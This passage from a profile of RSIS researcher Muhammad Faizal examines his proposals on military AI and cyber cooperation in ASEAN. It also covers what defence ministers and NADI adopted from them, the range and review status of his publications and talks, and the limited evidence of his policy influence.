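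CNA reported in July 2026 that Singapore would host the first ASEAN Regional Cyber Exercise alongside ACICE's annual symposium. How far this meets Faizal's concern depends on whether civilian responders train with the militaries. The need is also becoming more urgent. He had warned that attacks could spread more easily as a planned digital trade agreement connected ASEAN's economies. According to Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean’s economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*, ministers signed the agreement on 14 November 2026 and it is due to take effect 180 days later. That would be in May 2027, during Singapore's year as ASEAN chair.

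### What the ministers have adopted

Faizal wrote his August 2025 paper with the next ADMM in mind. He expected it in November, but the ministers met in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October. In their declaration, the ADMM (2025) adopted guidelines and a roadmap for the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network, with activities and milestones for improving members' cyber defences. They also adopted a paper on protecting undersea infrastructure, which Brunei, Singapore and Thailand had sponsored (MINDEF, *ASEAN Defence Ministers Reaffirm Commitment to Regional Peace*, 2025). On AI, they only welcomed their February statement. The declaration contains no rule on notice of drone deployments and no minimum level of human oversight.

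The defence institutes that advise the ministers through a network called NADI had asked for more at their August meeting in Pattaya, Thailand, which was devoted to AI. Faizal spoke there, and the final recommendations included his proposed exchanges between defence officials and ASEAN's civilian bodies, as well as the use of AI in the working groups' activities. They also included a code of responsible military AI and a regional centre for sharing intelligence on AI threats, both of which go beyond what he proposed.

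Some participants doubted that ASEAN's usual methods were adequate. Brigadier General Win Bo of Myanmar said that consensus and non-interference preserve trust but can slow the adoption of strong policies. Speakers from Indonesia and Malaysia called for binding rules, but the final recommendations do not use the word "binding". Their concern points to the main objection to Faizal's approach. If a measure needs every member's agreement but binds none of them, a government can ignore it once it considers a weapon useful.

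Faizal had expressed a similar doubt in May 2025, when he told Free Malaysia Today (*Asean urged to address AI threats amid South China Sea tensions*) that ASEAN states might adopt guidelines on military AI, but that it was uncertain if they would accept limits on their options in the South China Sea. He said that rules work better between countries that trust each other, and that the long negotiations with China over a code of conduct there gave more reason for pessimism than optimism.

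He offers a partial reply in his papers. He regards the military use of AI as "an unstoppable trend", so he looks for ways to make it less dangerous, and he expects trust to come from practical cooperation. This approach suits the danger he has in mind, which is conflict by mistake. A government that gives notice of a drone flight lowers the risk that a neighbour will mistake it for an attack, and it has reason to give notice even if nobody can compel it. ASEAN already relies on similar measures, including guidelines for encounters between military aircraft. The reply is much weaker when a government uses AI weapons deliberately or benefits from keeping its neighbours uncertain.

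It also depends on states continuing to talk when relations are bad. Thailand and Cambodia, both ASEAN members, fought along their border in July 2025. A month later, Thailand was at the Pattaya meeting, which discussed how to prevent misperception, but Cambodia did not attend. NADI gave no reason for Cambodia's absence.

In May 2025 Faizal also worried that a one-year chairmanship was too short for much progress on AI in defence, and he urged Malaysia to work with its successor, the Philippines. That December the Philippines named AI among the key areas for its year, according to The Star's *Philippines aims to push for practical defence cooperation for Asean members* (2025). At their October 2026 meeting in Cebu, the ministers adopted two documents, one marking 50 years of ASEAN's Treaty of Amity and Cooperation and the other marking 20 years of the ADMM, neither of which has AI in its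 title. When the ADMM-Plus met the next day, the Philippine defence secretary set out three priorities: international law, existing practical cooperation, and food and energy security, according to Angeles's *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus* (2026). Any limits on military AI in the South China Sea would mean little without China, but it sent only its defence attaché, reportedly its lowest-ranking representative at the forum so far.

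Singapore took over the chair of both ASEAN defence meetings on 29 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026). In June, Faizal had proposed that members work with Singapore on his three cyber security steps during its year as chair. All three steps rely on existing bodies and agreed norms, so the ministers could begin without negotiating a treaty.

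## Where does he publish and speak, and for whom?

Faizal writes mostly short commentary for officials, journalists and others who follow security policy. On 14 July 2026 his staff page at RSIS listed 116 publications and 39 talks:

| Type | Number | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Op-eds in outside media | 63 | 2016–2026 |
| RSIS Commentaries | 25 | 2016–2026 |
| Chapters in edited books | 8 | 2019–2026 |
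| IDSS Papers | 7 | 2022–2026 |
| RSIS policy reports | 5 | 2017–2020 |
| Outside "working papers" | 3 | 2019–2025 |
| RSIS event reports | 2 | 2020–2021 |
| RSIS working paper | 1 | 2020 |
| Edited book | 1 | 2017 |
| "Journal article" | 1 | 2017 |
| Talks | 39 | 2017–2026 |

The publication total is slightly too high because some pieces seem to appear twice. An article on how Singapore identifies state-backed hackers ran on CNA in July 2025 and as an RSIS Commentary four days later. A 2024 article in The Diplomat also became an RSIS Commentary, and a Modern Diplomacy article shares its title with a 2026 book chapter.

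RSIS does not mark co-authors in the list of its own series, so some work that appears to be his alone was written with others. For instance, *Disinformation and Online Harms*, an online bibliography, lists Benjamin Ang first on the July 2024 commentary about deepfakes.

### Formats and review

Op-eds, RSIS Commentaries and IDSS Papers make up 95 of the 116 publications. All three are roughly 1,000 to 1,300 words long, and a general reader can follow them.

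RSIS describes its Commentary series as a platform for "timely and, where appropriate, policy-relevant commentary" in a note under Faizal's *ASEAN moves to strengthen digital defence cooperation*. RSIS published that piece six days after its subject, the defence ministers' cyber security centre ACICE, opened on 18 July 2023. His commentary of 19 December 2016 was the series' 306th that year.

RSIS calls the IDSS Papers "commentaries" in the notice printed at the top, although their name sounds more academic. Muhammad Faizal's August 2025 paper on military AI was number 84 for the year and has web links where a journal article would have footnotes. The series has an editor, but RSIS does not mention peer review (examination by independent specialists before publication) for either series.

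He wrote most of his policy reports with co-authors. He is the fifth of six authors on *Fake News* (Vasu, Ang et al., 2018), which examines how false news spreads and how states might respond. His only RSIS working paper, from April 2020, considers what new technologies and geopolitics mean for Singapore. RSIS issues such papers "in a preliminary form" to stimulate discussion, according to the notice in another paper in the series, Jervis's *Iran* (2013).

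Two labels on the staff page are misleading. Of the three outside "working papers", one is an article on the website Small Wars Journal and another is a Modern Diplomacy article about piracy. Only the third, which he wrote for a Chinese military conference in 2025, is a working paper in the usual sense. The single "journal article" is a 2017 research paper on protecting the airspace above cities, which he published through the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. It is on SSRN, where scholars share papers that often have not been peer reviewed.

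Faizal's staff page lists no article in a peer-reviewed journal, which is normal for policy research at RSIS. In *A Review of 2025* (2026), the school separates scholarly research for academic journals and university presses from policy research, which it distributes quickly to "a wide range of readers". Nearly everything Faizal writes is policy research.

### Book chapters

The book chapters come closest to academic work, and he has written more of them lately. Six of the eight date from 2024 to 2026:

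- "ASEAN Digital Transformation and the US–China Technological Competition", with Sarah Teo, in *Strategic Currents: China and US Competition for Influence* (2024)
- "Digital Defence and ASEAN Political-Security Community", in *Decoding the Chessboard of Asian Geopolitics* (2025)
- "Foreign Fighters: Issues, Challenges, and Implications", in *Violent Extremism* (2025)
- "Responding to Conflict Below the Threshold of War", in *ASEAN in 2025* (2025)
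- "Geopolitics Meet Digital Security in ASEAN's Maritime Domain", in *Wiring the Domains* (2026)
- "Need for Better ASEAN Collaboration in Cybersecurity", in *Strategic Currents: New and Emerging Technologies* (2026)

His book chapters vary a good deal in depth. The chapter on digital defence is 28 pages long and the one with Teo is 24, while those on foreign fighters and maritime security are seven and eight. Current or former RSIS colleagues edited four of the six books. Academic publishers often send such books to reviewers, but RSIS does not indicate whether these were reviewed.

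### How to read his claims

As a former official, Faizal can say with some authority how a police force or ministry is likely to respond to a new technology. But, as in his early work, he relies on other people's evidence for what AI does or what a hacking group did, so those claims are only as reliable as the reports he links to.

Faizal wrote *Cyber Clashes Between Cambodia and Thailand Threaten ASEAN Stability* for Modern Diplomacy in July 2025, after a border clash that May. Thai media had reported that Cambodian hackers were attacking Thai government websites, and Cambodia accused Thai hackers of attacking Cambodian ones. The article is a good example of his method. He attributes each accusation to whoever made it, doesn't try to settle who was responsible, and warns that it may be hard to distinguish state-backed attackers from nationalists acting alone.

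His own contribution is to consider how the quarrel could affect regional cooperation. He points out that Cambodia was co-chairing the ADMM-Plus working group on cyber security with Australia until 2027, so a dispute between two members could affect a body that serves all the members. This observation is useful, and it relied more on knowledge of ASEAN's institutions than on new evidence.

In the article, Faizal suggested that a possible benefit of fighting in cyberspace was that it might satisfy nationalist feeling and keep the dispute below the level of armed conflict. The two armies were fighting within days, which shows the risk of writing so close to events. He returned to the conflict that September, with an article on ASEAN's military hotline, and again in January 2026.

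The top civil servants of Singapore's defence, home affairs and foreign ministries sit on the board of his employer, RSIS. The board sets the school's research objectives and approves its budget. RSIS states that its authors' views are their own, and there is no sign that officials vet what he writes. Still, he often assesses the policies of ministries represented on the board, and he used to work for one of those ministries, so an outside assessment is useful when he presents Singapore's practice as a model for the region.

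### From Singapore's media to regional outlets

Faizal published 32 op-eds before the gap in his published work between late 2021 and late 2022, and 31 after it. Before the gap, he wrote eight for three Singaporean news outlets (CNA, The Straits Times and TODAY) and four for Eurasia Review, a news and analysis website. He often addressed these to Singaporeans, even when the outlet was foreign. In June 2018, for example, he wrote "Why The Trump-Kim Summit Matters To The Average Singaporean" for Eurasia Review.

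Since November 2022 he has written only one op-ed for those three Singaporean outlets and none for Eurasia Review. More than half of his op-eds from this period were for two international sites, with nine for The Diplomat, an online magazine about the Asia-Pacific, and eight for Modern Diplomacy. He had written for The Diplomat since 2019, but he began writing for Modern Diplomacy only in this later period, with an op-ed on cooperation between ASEAN and the European Union. He has also written three times for The Jakarta Post.

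His outlets changed along with his subjects. An article on police use of contact-tracing data suits a Singaporean newspaper, while one on competition between China and the United States in cyberspace can interest readers anywhere in the region.

### Conferences and courses

RSIS's list of his talks leaves out two that he gave in 2025 to NADI, the network of ASEAN defence institutes, so the total is at least 41. He chaired or moderated three of the listed sessions, and the list is the only available record of most of the others.

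His early audiences were mostly people who work in policing and security. He spoke at a Home Team seminar on the psychology of cyber threats in October 2019 and at a Ministry of Home Affairs forum on hybrid threats the next month. In 2020 he appeared at two online events run by Cellebrite, a company that sells police forces tools for extracting data from phones. One was about contact tracing. RSIS lists no talk to a police or Home Team audience after October 2021.

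In September 2017, Faizal joined a panel on "Artificial Intelligence For Law Enforcement" at a conference on the security of cities. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which studies conflict and arms control, held the conference. Of his early talks, this was the closest to his later work on AI. He had published his commentary on AI and police analysts three months before.

Western security bodies have mostly asked him about Asia. In June 2021 he joined a closed-door discussion of Chinese influence in Europe, held by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. In November 2022 he lectured on ASEAN perspectives on NATO's interest in the Indo-Pacific for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which trains officials and military officers. According to his author page at The Geopolitics, he also spoke on protecting critical infrastructure at a conference in Warsaw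 in November 2025.

He spoke at two Chinese military forums in 2025. The first, in June, was an exchange between Chinese and ASEAN defence think tanks, organised by the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army. He spoke about how ASEAN's security institutions might change. RSIS lists the exchange among the events its researchers attend, so he may have represented the school. The second, in September, was a seminar for young officers and scholars at the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, China's main international defence conference. In October he published an article on what China was trying to communicate through the forum.

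In February 2026 he spoke in Budapest on a panel about the international race for technology, at a conference run by Hungarian and Indian think tanks. In April he addressed a regional management meeting of the United Nations Development Programme on the "new world disorder" in the Asia-Pacific. In May he spoke at the National University of Timor-Leste, where he had also lectured in 2023.

### Evidence of influence

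According to RSIS, he was a regular commentator on terrorism, cyber threats and influence operations for international media, including Singapore's MediaCorp. RSIS's *Countries educating citizens as spy war heats up* records a Straits Times article that quoted him while he was at CENS, and RSIS notes a later quotation in This Week in Asia, part of the South China Morning Post. In May 2025, Free Malaysia Today reported his warning that countries with claims in the South China Sea should prepare for propaganda made with AI. These quotations give little indication of whether anyone in government acts on his advice.

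Other outlets republish his work. GovInsider, a site for public officials, reprinted his 2023 commentary on ACICE. Four outlets reprinted an article on cyber threats that he wrote for 360info in 2024, though 360info offers its articles for free reuse. Under an informal agreement with RSIS, the Romanian Institute for Europe-Asia Studies posted a summary of his August 2025 paper with a link to it.

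Specialists have made some use of the 2018 report on fake news. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, recommended it as "timely, important and relevant" in a short notice titled *Fake News*, and a later academic book cites it. Six people wrote the report, and Faizal was not the lead author. His CENS colleagues addressed lawmakers more directly that year by giving written and oral evidence to a parliamentary committee on online falsehoods. CENS (2019) later compiled that evidence, but no available record connects Faizal with it.

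The best evidence of Faizal's own influence comes from his work with NADI, which advises ASEAN's defence ministers and has RSIS as its secretariat. Both of his 2025 IDSS Papers grew out of this work. According to the report hosted by RSIS, he presented the first paper's main proposals at NADI's annual meeting. The paper was published shortly afterwards, on 9 May. The second came out on 29 August, the last day of the meeting in Pattaya where he presented its argument.

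The annual meeting adopted little of what he proposed. The delegates recommended using new technology in tabletop exercises, as he had, but did not take up his plan for linking technology projects to ASEAN unity. He did better in Pattaya, where NADI recommended the exchanges he had proposed between defence officials and ASEAN's civilian bodies. That proposal does not appear in NADI's summaries of the other presentations, so it very probably came from him, although NADI does not credit anyone.

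Faizal wanted the exchanges to deal with the risks of AI and its responsible use, but NADI recommended them mainly as a way to advance AI to counter threats such as disasters and crime, "while remaining mindful of risks". The chairman was to send the report to the defence ministers through their senior officials, but the ministers' declaration that October contained nothing new on AI.
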